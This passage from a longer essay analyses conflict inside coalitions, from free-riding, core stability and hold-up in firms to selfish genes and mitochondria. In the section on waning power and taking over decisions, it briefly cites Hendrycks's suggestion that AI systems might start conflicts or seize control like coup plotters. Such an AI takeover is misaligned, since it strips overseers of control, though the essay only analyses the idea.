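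The effect of group size depends on what the programmers produce. When they sell the program and divide the income, a larger group earns no more than a pair. Suppose instead that they write a tool for their own use, and each unit of effort is worth 2 to every member, however many others have a copy. Each member then works at 2 whatever the size of the group, so eight members do four times as much as two. They still fall short of the best result, which is 16 per member because each unit of effort benefits all eight. Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of the ideal holds in both cases, but his claim that they do less for their common interests fails when they make the tool.

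*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argues that the second kind of case is more common in politics. The paper accepts that Olson is right when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number who share it. Suppose a university department needs one computer terminal for every two members, and anyone may use any terminal. A person who buys one for $500 gets a tenth of the benefit in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of a hundred. The purchase is worthwhile only if that person values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. By contrast, a campaign for a new law costs about the same however many people the law would help.

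When the cost is fixed, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagine that one computer user in a hundred has both the money and the desire to connect a whole site to an international network. If *p* is that probability, a site with *n* users gets its connection with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This is about 10 per cent for a site with ten users, about 60 per cent for one with a hundred, and almost 100 per cent for one with a thousand. The connection exists even though most users still free-ride on it.

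The effect of group size also depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. Esteban and Ray model groups that compete for a prize by contributing money or time, and find that if the cost rises at least as steeply as a quadratic function, larger groups are more effective even when members have to divide the prize. The programmers' quadratic cost is on the boundary, which is why their joint income stayed at 4 without rivals. If effort cost them *e*³/3 instead, two members would each work at 1 and eight would each work at 0.5, so the eight would do twice as much in total. Such steep costs are plausible when people contribute time, because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. Esteban and Ray therefore expect campaigns by poorer people, who give time, to involve large groups, while richer people who can give money may organize in small ones.

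The evidence on group size is mixed. Oliver and Marwell cite studies of American riots and campus protests in the 1960s in which population size was the best predictor of unrest. These studies show that larger populations act more often, but not that they get more of what they want. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people, in which large groups provided a shared good as well as small ones did, although one person's contribution made almost no difference. However, *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) shows that small teams can write more efficient contracts when an employer sees only their joint output, and finds American employment data consistent with this.

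Olson himself had to explain why large voluntary organizations exist at all. He answered that they also offer members something outsiders cannot share. The older encyclopedia entry gives the examples of outings with the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, and the cheap insurance that early trade unions provided. People may join a union for the insurance and, by doing so, help pay for its campaigns. Their private interest then supports the shared goal, but they have less reason to stay if they can buy the same thing elsewhere.

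### Members who care about the goal

Members in all these models have a limited set of motives, but people in real coalitions often care about more than their own share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes external solutions to free-riding, such as penalties, from internal ones, which change what people want. It attributes an internal solution to Socrates, who held that justice is part of a person's own good, so nobody truly gains by acting unjustly.

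Whether caring solves the problem depends on what the members care about. If Clara values Dan's income as much as her own, an extra unit of effort is worth the full 2 to her, and she works at 2. Weaker concern also helps, especially in a large group, where many people benefit from each member's work. Among 100 programmers who divide the income equally, a selfish member works at 0.02, while one who values each colleague's income a tenth as much as their own works at about 0.22.

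Caring about the goal itself has a different effect. Suppose that Clara and Dan are proud of their program, and each gets an extra half unit of value from every unit it earns, whoever receives the money. Each now works at 2, which would be the best effort for the pair without their pride. But pride also makes success more valuable to them, which raises the best effort to 4. Counting their pride, they each net 6 at an effort of 2 and would each net 8 at 4. They still free-ride, because each enjoys the success that the other's work brings about. People devoted to a cause may therefore do a great deal for it and still leave too much of the work to each other.

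Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson (2026), in *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*, argue that in public policy, too, commitment to an overarching goal may not be enough when many agents have to contribute, because each must also be motivated to do its own part. For example, many people who accept the need for far-reaching action on climate change justify doing nothing by demanding that others act first.

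Some experiments suggest that people do feel an obligation to do their part. In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, people worked on separate tasks under three payment schemes: equal sharing, pay for individual output, and a winner-take-all prize. Teams produced the most under equal sharing, although standard theory predicts that it will do badly. The gain came from the less able workers, who the researchers suggest wanted to avoid the guilt of letting the others down. However, each person's contribution was identifiable, whereas Holmström's theorem applies only when contributions are not. People may feel guilt about a poor contribution more easily when it can be traced to them.

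## How new conflicts arise while members cooperate

Clara and Dan had a reason to slack from the start. Other conflicts appear only later, in coalitions whose members were content at first and still want the same joint result. These can arise when a member gets better offers elsewhere, becomes harder to replace, starts to expect the partnership to end, or gains control over the coalition's decisions.

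### Better offers elsewhere

Suppose Clara, Dan and a third programmer, Eva, run a firm that earns 1 million a year. Any two could earn 0.6 million without the third, and none could earn anything alone. If they divide the million equally, any two receive about 0.67 million together, which is more than they could earn as a pair. The equal split is therefore in the core, meaning that no subgroup could earn more by leaving.

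Some unequal splits are in the core too. Clara cannot receive more than 0.4 million, because Dan and Eva together must get at least 0.6 million. The same limit applies to Dan and Eva, so every division in the core gives each member between 0.2 and 0.4 million.

Over the years the three learn one another's work, until any two could earn 0.8 million. They still earn most as a group of three, but now no division of the million is stable. Let *a* be what any pair could earn. A stable division has to satisfy three conditions:

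*x*(Clara) + *x*(Dan) ≥ *a*

*x*(Clara) + *x*(Eva) ≥ *a*

*x*(Dan) + *x*(Eva) ≥ *a*

Adding them up counts every share twice, so twice the total must be at least 3*a*. The total is 1, so *a* can be at most 2/3, and 0.8 is above that limit.

If the programmers split the million equally, Clara and Dan could gain by leaving together and taking 0.4 million each. Eva, who would then have nothing, could offer Clara 0.5 million to work with her and keep 0.3 million. Dan could then offer Eva 0.4 million, leaving Clara out. Any pair would earn 0.2 million less than all three would together.

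The firm may stay together even if its core is empty. The core depends only on whether a subgroup could gain by leaving, not on what would happen next. Clara might stay because she expects that Dan would soon desert her for Eva. But she or any of the others could reopen the question of pay at any time.

The trouble arose because the programmers' new skills raised what a pair could earn but not what all three could earn together. If their joint income had also grown, to 1.2 million, an equal split would give any two of them 0.8 million and would be stable again. In general, a split can be stable only if the three together earn at least one and a half times as much as a pair.

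The core concerns what members could get elsewhere, but members also argue about what they deserve. One standard answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that member arrives. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival. With *n* members, it is

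φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)],

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders and *P* is the set of members who arrived before *i*.

The first programmer to arrive adds nothing, the second adds *a*, and the third adds 1 − *a*. Each programmer is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, whatever *a* is. By this measure, the equal split is equally fair whether a pair could earn 0.6 million or 0.8 million, but it is stable only in the first case.

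Now suppose that only Clara and Dan learn each other's work. They could earn 0.8 million as a pair, while Eva could still earn 0.6 million with either of them. The only division that remains stable gives Clara and Dan 0.4 million each and Eva 0.2 million. The Shapley value would give Eva about 0.27 million and the other two about 0.37 million each. No division satisfies both Clara and Dan's claim, based on what they could earn without Eva, and Eva's claim, based on what she contributes. This conflict arises even though Eva works as well as before and all three still want the firm to prosper.

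### Members who are hard to replace

A member can also gain bargaining power without getting a better offer, if the others come to depend on it. *The Core*, a set of game theory teaching slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which four political parties have $100 million to divide. A proposal needs the support of A, B and either C or D. Any division of the whole sum between A and B is in the core. C and D get nothing, even though one of them must support the proposal, because each can take the other's place.

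The same thing could happen to the three programmers. Suppose any two of them can earn 0.6 million, as at the start, and Clara then rewrites the program so that only she understands it. Dan and Eva can now earn nothing without her, while she can still earn 0.6 million with either of them. The largest share she can take in a stable division rises from 0.4 million to the whole million, though her prospects outside the firm are no better.

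Economists call it a hold-up problem when a member has made an investment that is worth little outside the partnership and another member can exploit this. Suppose that Anna could spend 8,000 of her own money on chargers for the delivery firm's vans, and that the chargers would save the firm 12,000. The only suitable site is Ben's garage, and nobody could move the chargers once they were installed. Ben could then refuse to let the vans charge there unless Anna agreed to split the saving equally. She would have spent 8,000 to get 6,000. If she foresees this, she won't buy the chargers, and they will miss a net gain of 4,000.

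Ben's demand would only move money from Anna to himself, but the firm as a whole loses because Anna avoids an investment that would leave her dependent on him. They could prevent this with a contract that repays her 8,000 first, but no contract covers every investment and every change of circumstances. In *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organizations, Gaba and Joseph (2023) name this inability to write complete contracts as one reason conflict persists inside firms.

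Some evidence from universities fits the idea that members gain power and can demand more when others need what they bring in. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) cites a 1974 study by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who found that the best predictor of an academic department's power was its share of the university's outside grants and contracts. Powerful departments in turn obtained large parts of the internal budget. However, these findings don't show that the departments threatened to withhold anything.

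### When the end is near

Members often cooperate today because they want the others to cooperate tomorrow. That reason weakens as the partnership approaches its end.

Suppose two partners repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. In each round, the partners receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer receives 5 and the other nothing. After each round, they play another with probability *p*. Each partner threatens permanent retaliation, which means it will cooperate until the other betrays, then betray in every later round.

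If both always cooperate, each can expect

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

A partner who betrays receives 5 once and then 1 in every later round, and so can expect

5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal when

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least 0.5. A partner who betrays gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat deters betrayal only if the partners expect at least one more round on average.

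With a 0.9 chance of another round, cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14. If the chance falls to 0.4, because a contract is running out or a partner is thinking of retiring, cooperation is worth 5 and betrayal about 5.7, even though the payoffs in each round haven't changed. If both partners know which round will be the last, neither can be punished later for betraying in that round, so both betray. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

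A probability *p* above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since partners who expect only betrayal from each other will both betray. The threshold also depends on how quickly partners notice a betrayal. If Anna takes an extra round to notice that Ben is overcharging, he can collect 5 twice before she retaliates, and *p* must be at least 0.71 to deter him.

A member may also turn on the others because it expects to become weaker. Hendrycks uses this argument to explain why states, and perhaps AI systems, might start a conflict that leaves both sides worse off. Suppose two partners will have 100 to divide next year. If they fight for control now, each loses 10 and the older partner has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, so it expects to end up with 60. By next year that chance will have fallen to 40 per cent, so a fight would be worth 30 to the older partner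 and 50 to the younger. The older partner could then expect between 30 and 50 from a settlement, which is less than it expects from fighting now.

Both would gain if the younger partner could make a binding promise to give the older one 65 next year. But by then the younger partner could get at least 50 by fighting, and would have no reason to hand over so much. Hendrycks classes this as a commitment problem. The older partner attacks now because the younger one cannot make such a promise, even though they agree on how strong each of them is.

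### Taking over the decisions

A member who takes over a coalition's decisions can change what it pursues, whereas demands for more money leave its purpose unchanged. Hendrycks compares this kind of conflict to a political coup. Plotters need only an interest in control and a chance to take it, even if they did not oppose the system from the start. Years of cooperation may create that chance by giving them offices, information and allies.

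Decision rules affect how easily this can happen. If the three programmers divide their million by majority vote, any two of them can award themselves the whole sum without leaving the firm. Each pair can then in effect secure 1 million, far above the limit of 2/3 million, so no division is stable. Requiring unanimity prevents anyone from being outvoted, but it also lets each programmer block a decision until the others pay, a problem known as hold-up.

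Control is also hard to divide. In Hendrycks's example, two friends can share the last sandwich in a shop but not the last jacket, and a company usually has one chief executive. A side payment may settle such a dispute, with one party taking the indivisible thing and compensating the other. Hendrycks adds that this works only when the payment is worth more to the recipient than the thing itself. He cites the $20 million the United States paid Spain for the Philippines, but the United States had already defeated Spain, so the payment is better evidence that compensation can help end a fight than that it can prevent one. A rival who wants the chief executive's salary may accept money to stand aside, but one who wants to change the company's direction may refuse any sum.

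Those who gain control can often keep it. Pfeffer and Salancik, whom Levinthal and Pham quote, observed that a dominant group can write the rules, assign the roles and design the information systems, and so limit what others can do. They proposed measuring how entrenched a group is by how serious a problem must become before the organization responds. A forum essay, *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, calls an agent coherent when its subagents can disagree and still act as a functioning coalition. It holds that a coalition is much less robust when its coherence comes from its leaders' tight control.

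### The firm as a coalition

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March treated conflicts like these as the normal condition of a business. They argued that only individuals have goals. They described a firm's goals as the terms its members have most recently agreed on and keep renegotiating. Gaba and Joseph explain that the theory assumes members' goals never truly align. Firms reach what Cyert and March called a quasi-resolution of conflict, a temporary compromise that lets work continue while the disagreement remains.

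Coalition members can use side payments to reach agreement. A manager who loses an argument over a new factory may get a larger budget or a promise about the next project. In 1962, March described the executive as a political broker, but he doubted that simple payments alone could settle the conflicts. Many members care about what the firm does as well as what they get from it.

Firms can also tolerate conflict when they have slack, meaning more resources than they need to keep every member. Cyert and March's examples include dividends and wages higher than necessary and prices lower than necessary. Anna and Ben earn 100,000 together and could earn 70,000 apart, so they have 30,000 of slack. Anna may put up with an inflated garage bill of 5,000 while the firm does well. If its earnings fell to 72,000, the same bill would leave them 67,000, less than they could earn apart.

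In Cyert and March's theory, slack, the spare resources that economists often see as waste, also reduces conflict, because projects with different aims can coexist when they don't compete for the same money. Gaba and Joseph point out that firms also spend slack on innovation, and that the theory doesn't explain when they will do that and when they will use it to reduce conflict.

A third way to live with conflict is to attend to goals one at a time, as Komatsu did with quality and then costs. In Cyert and March's firm, this spares managers from weighing several goals at once. It also helps politically, because departments with different goals, such as purchasing and repair at a washing-machine company, would never have to agree on which goal matters more.

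The evidence that firms deal with their goals in turn is mixed. Gaba and Joseph cite research in which managers reacted to poor results on a less important goal only when a more important one was going well. But a study of airlines found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when profits were low. Replacing unsafe aircraft is expensive, so a firm that took its goals in turn might have put safety off until profits recovered. The researchers explain the stronger response by arguing that an airline in financial trouble might not survive an accident.

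Some firms separate the members who quarrel. At Motorola, the electronics company, head office and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity, while an older division saw it as a threat. The two divisions competed for the same customers and internal funding. According to Gaba and Joseph, separating them turned a destructive conflict into useful competition and let the older division's managers concentrate on neglected parts of their own technology. They caution that dividing an organization reduces conflict over coordination only when the parts' tasks aren't closely linked. Separating the three programmers would end their arguments about pay, but they would also lose the extra income they earn by working together.

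Cyert and March's theory is hard to test because open conflict is rare among top managers. Gaba and Joseph acknowledge that researchers often assume hidden conflict explains a decision but don't measure the conflict. A simulation avoids this problem because its designers can set the strength of the conflict and observe its effects.

### A simulation of internal politics

Levinthal and Pham simulated a company with three divisions, each serving its own market. The company makes two decisions that affect all three. The first is which core technology to use. A division that makes televisions, for example, might want a different kind of screen from one that makes smartphones. The second is whether to judge the divisions by a measure such as sales growth or one such as net income. A division in a young market will look better on growth, however well it runs its business.

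Each division also makes seven decisions of its own, each with two settings. The payoff from each setting depends on the company's technology, and the researchers draw these payoffs at random. The strength of the goal conflict is a number δ between 0 and 1, which determines how much the performance measure affects the payoffs. When the measure suits a division, each payoff lies between δ/2 and 1. When it doesn't, each lies between 0 and 1 − δ/2. At δ = 0 the divisions have no systematic reason to disagree about the measure. At δ = 1 a division's worst payoff under the measure that suits it is at least as good as its best payoff under the other.

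In every period each division tries changing one of its seven decisions and keeps the change if its own results improve. The company then reviews either its technology or its performance measure. Levinthal and Pham compared two ways of doing this:

- In the political company, each division supports whatever would give it the better results, and its influence equals its share of the company's total performance.
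- In the other company, a leader adds up the effects on all three divisions and chooses the option with the higher total.

Both versions look only at immediate effects, with the divisions' own decisions held fixed.

When the three markets stayed the same size, decisions by the leader turned out better than decisions made through politics among the divisions. Under politics, divisions that happened to benefit from the original performance measure had better results, and they used the influence this gave them to keep the measure. With δ above 0.5, the measure that the researchers had picked at random at the start survived about 85 per cent of the time. In the same range, the leader almost always found the best measure, but the leader found the best technology less than 70 per cent of the time at any level of conflict. By the time the leader reviewed the technology, the divisions had adapted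 to the existing one, so the alternative looked worse than it was.

Levinthal and Pham then let one randomly chosen market grow from a size of 1 to 21 over 200 periods, while the other two stayed at 1. The political company now performed better on average when δ was low or moderate, but the leader did better again when δ was above about 0.5.

Politics helped because it made the company's course easier to change. Suppose the growing division would gain 0.15 from a new technology, while each of the other two would lose 0.1. The leader refuses because the total would fall by 0.05. In the political company, the change goes through if the growing division has more than half the influence, because the size of the others' losses doesn't count. The growing division can then adapt its decisions to the new technology, and its gain increases with its market.

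With δ below 0.4, the leader changed strategy only when the existing one did not suit divisions serving more than 75 per cent of the total market. The political company changed when those divisions' share was 60 to 65 per cent, and the best point to change would have been 50 per cent. If only the growing division objects, that share reaches 50 per cent after 10 periods, 60 per cent after 20 and 75 per cent after 50. In the simulations with δ between 0 and 0.3, the leader first changed strategy roughly 35 to 48 periods after the political company did.

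Strong conflict reverses the result because a division's influence no longer matches the size of its market. Suppose the performance measure suits two divisions, which each score 0.8, but not a third, growing division, which scores 0.4. The growing division's market must be four times as large as each of the others' before it has as much influence as the two together. Strong conflict makes it more obvious to the leader which measure is better for the company as a whole, so the change comes sooner.

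To test this explanation, Levinthal and Pham removed the divisions' own decisions from the simulation, so that nobody could adapt to the existing strategy. The leader then usually achieved the best possible result and changed course when the dissatisfied divisions reached about half the market. Politics did worse than the leader at every level of conflict. It therefore had an advantage in the main simulation because it broke up a strategy to which everyone had adapted, and this advantage depended on the leader judging each alternative by its immediate effects. A leader who gave the divisions time to adjust before judging a new technology might not need the politics. Giving each division an equal vote did much worse than both other methods in the changing market, because equal votes didn't reflect how large one market had become.

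The main findings held when the researchers varied the number of divisions from two to ten. But the simulated divisions pursue their private interests only by pressing for the strategy that suits them. They don't free-ride, hide information, threaten to leave or trade support on one issue for support on another. The benefit Levinthal and Pham found comes from open disagreement about the company's direction, with each division's influence roughly matching its contribution. This benefit disappears when those in power can use the performance measure to inflate their own contribution.

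## Genomes and symbioses as coalitions

Biologists describe a genome, or an animal and the microbes inside it, in much the same terms as a firm with several partners, although genes and bacteria cannot choose to join anything. The interest of a gene or a bacterium is its transmission, meaning the number of its copies that reach later generations. Two genes are in conflict when the same change raises that number for one and lowers it for the other.

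An organism's genes usually have the same interests. A gene that helps a deer outrun wolves ends up in more fawns, and so do the deer's other genes. The deer's reproduction is in effect their shared goal, and a gene's interests differ from the others' only where it can gain in some other way.

Gardner and Ubeda (2017) define conflict within a genome as a case where its genes have different agendas. They use "gene" to mean a physical piece of nucleic acid, not a particular variant, so even two identical copies in one body can be in conflict. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, describe David Haig's example of a mammalian gene that makes a fetus draw more food from its mother, at the expense of her later offspring. If those offspring have other fathers, only the copy that the fetus got from its mother loses when they suffer, because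 each of them has an even chance of carrying it. The copy from the father therefore does best at a faster rate of fetal growth than the copy from the mother does.

According to Rautiala and Gardner (2023), conflict between two gene copies over a trait is most intense when the trait lies between their optima, because any change that helps one copy then harms the other. Outside that range, the same change can help both. For example, neither copy gains from a fetus too small to survive.

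### Queller's two kinds of union

Many large steps in the history of life occurred when independent units merged into a bigger one, as Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, describes. David Queller, an evolutionary biologist, distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which related units of the same kind stay together, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated units of different kinds join. He compares them in a set of lecture slides, *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* (2013):

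| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Alike and interchangeable | Unlike and not interchangeable |
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Cell nucleus and mitochondria, genes in a chromosome |
| Do some units give up reproducing? | Yes | No |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| What controls conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

Egalitarian transitions fit the definition of a coalition well. Mitochondria, which release energy from food inside our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* gives the example of aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria that live inside them. In both cases the partners had separate lines of descent before they joined, and each supplied something the other lacked.

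Fraternal transitions do not fit modularization nearly as well, although a body does divide its work among specialized cells. No one assigns a liver cell a subgoal that omits part of what the body needs. The cell carries the same genes as the body's eggs or sperm, so the body passes on copies of those genes when it reproduces. The cell's interests therefore coincide with the body's until a mutation gives it different genes. If the mutation makes the cell divide faster, its descendants can multiply in ways that harm the body and may become a cancer. This conflict comes from a mutation within the body, rather than from a badly chosen target or an interest that the cell brought with it.

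A body's closest equivalent to a badly chosen subgoal may be a mistaken local response. Immune cells, for example, gain nothing when they react to harmless pollen as if it were an infection.

An insect colony is also fraternal, but its members are not genetically identical, so their interests differ from birth and the colony is a coalition of relatives. Queller's distinction is about how alike the partners are, and it does not separate the two causes of goal conflict.

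Kinship also limits which mutant cells can do lasting damage. The biologist Leo Buss argued that competition between genetically different cells shaped how animal bodies develop. Queller responds in a set of slides that most animals start from a single cell, which affects how often a cheating mutant can gain. A mutant that divides faster gains at every cell division, while one that pushes its way into the tissue that makes eggs or sperm gains only once. Offspring that inherit this second mutation carry it in all their cells, so it has no normal cells left to exploit but still harms the body. Queller concludes that bodies may have needed controls against fast division, but probably not against the other kinds of cheating Buss described. Most cancers are never passed on to offspring, because the tumour dies with the patient, so new cases arise from new mutations.

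### Mitochondria that stop plants making pollen

Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen. In most species, a plant passes on its mitochondrial genes only through its seeds. Some of these genes stop a plant from making pollen, which may leave it with more resources for seeds.

Suppose plants never fertilize themselves, plants without pollen are rare, and an ordinary plant's success counts as 1 through its seeds and 1 through its pollen. Its nuclear genes travel by both routes and score 2, while its mitochondria travel only through seeds and score 1. If a plant without pollen sets 20 per cent more seed, both score 1.2, so its mitochondria gain and its nuclear genes lose.

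More generally, let such a plant set 1 + *k* times the usual amount of seed. Sterility benefits the mitochondria if

1 + *k* > 1,

and benefits the nuclear genes only if

1 + *k* > 2.

When *k* lies between 0 and 1, between no gain in seed and a doubling, the two interests are opposed.

With *k* = 0.2, the ratio of sterile to ordinary plants grows by a fifth each generation, as long as there is enough pollen for every seed. A sterilizing gene that starts in one plant in a thousand would be in half of all plants after about 38 generations. If it kept spreading, pollen would run out and the population would die out.

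A nuclear gene that restores pollen can prevent this, and selection favours it more strongly as sterility becomes more common. While sterile plants are rare, restoring pollen raises the score of a plant's nuclear genes from 1.2 to 2. When half the plants are sterile, it raises the score from 1.2 to 3.2. The average plant then sets 1.1 units of seed, and because only half the plants make pollen, each of those fathers 2.2 units and sets 1 itself.

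Restorer genes don't always eliminate plants without pollen. According to *Silene, a versatile model system*, a review of research on the campions, such plants persist only if restoring pollen reduces fitness in some other way. Otherwise, the restorer would spread to every plant. Another gene may also block the restorer. *Multilocus Sex Determination Revealed in Two Populations of Gynodioecious Wild Strawberry* proposes a model in which one nuclear gene restores pollen and a second blocks the first.

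The best evidence here comes from annual mercury, a wind-pollinated herb. Nguyen, Martignier and Pannell (2024), in *Widespread male sterility and trioecy in androdioecious Mercurialis annua*, surveyed 109 populations in Spain and Portugal. About 5 per cent of the plants were female, which set seed but made no working pollen. 8 per cent were male, and the rest made both seed and pollen.

In a garden experiment, the females set about 7 per cent more seeds per gram of plant than the hermaphrodites, which make both seeds and pollen. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers put the largest plausible advantage at about 12 per cent. A gene outside the nucleus that stops pollen production can spread if females set even slightly more seeds. A nuclear gene with the same effect would need females to set twice as many, unless self-fertilization were severely harmful, and earlier studies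 of the species had found no evidence of that.

Breeding experiments supported the same conclusion. When hermaphrodites fertilized themselves, about a quarter of their offspring were female, as expected if each parent carried a sterilizing gene outside the nucleus and one copy of a nuclear restorer. A quarter of the offspring would then inherit no restorer. Crossing such a hermaphrodite with a female should produce half females, but five families had clearly fewer, which suggests a second restorer. Nguyen and colleagues chose the simplest model that fitted these proportions and accept that the genetics may be more complicated.

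These results imply that many ordinary-looking plants carry both a sterilizing gene and a gene that suppresses it, so a conflict may be invisible while one side is winning. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past for Arabidopsis* reports hidden male sterility in thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, and suggests that the species may once have had female plants as well as hermaphrodites.

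### A gene that cheats in the making of sperm

Genes in the nucleus can also conflict with one another. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines its subject as pieces of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when the organism gains nothing or is harmed.

One well-studied example is *Segregation Distorter*, in fruit flies. A male with one copy often passes it to 95 per cent or more of his offspring, instead of the expected half, because it disrupts the development of sperm that carry the other version. Females with one copy pass it to half their offspring.

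Suppose that such a gene is rare, so that a carrier almost always has just one copy. If males pass it to 95 per cent of their offspring and females to 50 per cent, the average is 72.5 per cent, or 1.45 times the fair share. If carriers of both sexes have a fraction *s* fewer offspring than other flies, the gene still spreads when

1.45 × (1 − *s*) > 1,

which means whenever *s* is below about 0.31. Genes on other chromosomes suffer the same loss of offspring and get nothing in return. The advantage shrinks as the cheating gene becomes common, because a fly with two copies has no rival version to eliminate.

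The way a host lives can reduce the harm a cheating gene does to it, which lets the gene spread further. Schenkel, Patten and Ågren discuss this in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* for several kinds of these genes, including some that kill offspring that don't inherit them. If a mother bears ten young but can feed only five, a gene that kills five early may not reduce the number she raises.

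### Gut bacteria after antibiotics

Many people carry the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* without symptoms, because other gut bacteria keep it scarce. An antibiotic may kill those competitors while *C. difficile* survives as spores. It then multiplies and releases toxins that inflame the bowel. The resulting diarrhoea harms the patient but spreads spores to new hosts.

The drug created the opportunity for conflict from outside by removing the competitors that had held *C. difficile* in check. The bacterium also has an outside option that mitochondria lack, because its descendants can move to another person. However, it is doubtful that *C. difficile* counts as a member of a coalition. Many gut bacteria help us digest food, but it contributes little that we know of, so it may be more like a lodger that turns destructive than a partner that betrays the others.

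### Selection within and between groups

Cheating can pay inside a group and still make groups of cheats do badly. The multilevel Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates the two effects. Let *z* be a trait and *w* the number of offspring an individual leaves, and let *Z* and *W* be the averages of these in each group. If groups are equal in size and offspring inherit the trait exactly, the average trait changes by Δ*z* in one generation, where

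(average *w*) × Δ*z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average of Cov(*w*, *z*) within groups.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The first term on the right is selection between groups and the second is selection within them.

In a simple example, two patches have ten plants each, and *z* is 1 for a plant whose mitochondria make it male-sterile and 0 for any other plant. The first patch has two male-sterile plants and plenty of pollen, so its ordinary plants set 10 seeds each and its male-sterile plants set 12. The second has eight male-sterile plants and too little pollen, so its ordinary plants set 5 seeds each and its male-sterile plants set 6.

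The share of sterile plants rises in both patches, from 20 to 23 per cent in the first and from 80 to 83 per cent in the second. But the second patch produces only 58 seeds, compared with 104 from the first. Of all 162 seeds, 72 carry the sterilizing gene, so its overall share falls from 50 to 44 per cent.

The equation gives the same answer. The patches average 10.4 and 5.8 seeds per plant, and their shares of sterile plants are 0.2 and 0.8, so the covariance between patches is −0.69. The covariances within the patches are 0.32 and 0.16, which average 0.24. Adding −0.69 and 0.24 gives −0.45, and dividing that by the overall average of 8.1 seeds per plant gives a fall of about 0.056.

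The result depends on the patches having different proportions of sterile plants. If wind mixed the seeds so that every patch had 44 per cent sterile plants, selection between patches would stop and the gene would spread again.

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, warns against treating the two terms as separate forces. A group consists of its members, and if its size is limited, it cannot succeed in the long run unless they do. In his example, two groups have two members each, and every member leaves as many offspring as its trait score. The scores are 1 and 2 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. Bourrat then lowers the score of 2 in the second group to 1 but keeps the numbers of offspring the same. The strength of selection within that group falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the strength of selection between groups also rises from 0.5 to 1.

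The equation can also indicate group selection where there is none. If tall animals have more young and happen to live with other tall animals, it assigns the whole effect to the groups, even when the animals never affect one another. The example avoids this problem because its plants do affect one another: a patch with little pollen sets less seed. But Bourrat's first objection still applies, because the terms −0.69 and 0.24 divide up one season's seeds, and a change to a single plant would generally alter both.

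### What keeps the conflict in check

Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each of an organism's two copies of a gene an even chance of being passed on. A gene that cannot bias those odds can usually spread only by helping the organism or its relatives to reproduce. The two programmers, Clara and Dan, slacked despite equal sharing because each bore the burden of their own effort. In a genome, the organism bears both the burden and the benefit, so a gene gains nothing by doing less.

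Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent also prevents conflict between two unrelated sets of mitochondria inside each offspring. Ågren and Patten describe a model by Laurence Hurst and W. D. Hamilton in which the risk of this conflict explains why there are separate sexes. In the model, a nuclear gene that destroys its own cell's mitochondria at mating can spread if it is linked to a gene for mating with the opposite type. Hurst and Hamilton also compared living species and found separate sexes only in those whose cells fuse when they mate, which brings two sets of mitochondria together, and not in those that exchange only nuclei.

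In plants, the same arrangement that settles one conflict creates another over pollen. If mitochondria were inherited through pollen as well as seeds, male sterility would reduce their transmission, just as it does for nuclear genes.

Partners that can reproduce only together have no outside option. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes how this can arise when a host's offspring start to inherit its microbes instead of picking them up from their surroundings. A *Buchnera* bacterium that kills its aphid before the aphid breeds leaves no descendants, whereas *C. difficile* can leave many after making its host ill. But partners' interests can still conflict if they share only part of the host's reproduction. Mitochondria cannot leave a plant, but they can gain by sacrificing its pollen because they are usually inherited only through its seeds.

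Policing makes cheating fail, as the restorer genes do. Queller's slides give examples from bees, ants and wasps, whose males develop from unfertilized eggs. Workers can therefore produce sons without mating, but other workers often eat these eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8 if the queen mated once, but only about 1/8 if the queen mated with many males. Eating workers' eggs should therefore benefit a worker's genes only if the queen mated with many males. The slides cite research by Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks in which fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing.

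Preventing selfish behaviour wastes less than punishing it. Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens through the food they give them. In the stingless bee *Melipona beecheii*, all larvae get the same food, and about 16 per cent of females develop into queens, far more than the colony can use. The workers behead nearly all of these queens within a day.

### The paradox of the organism

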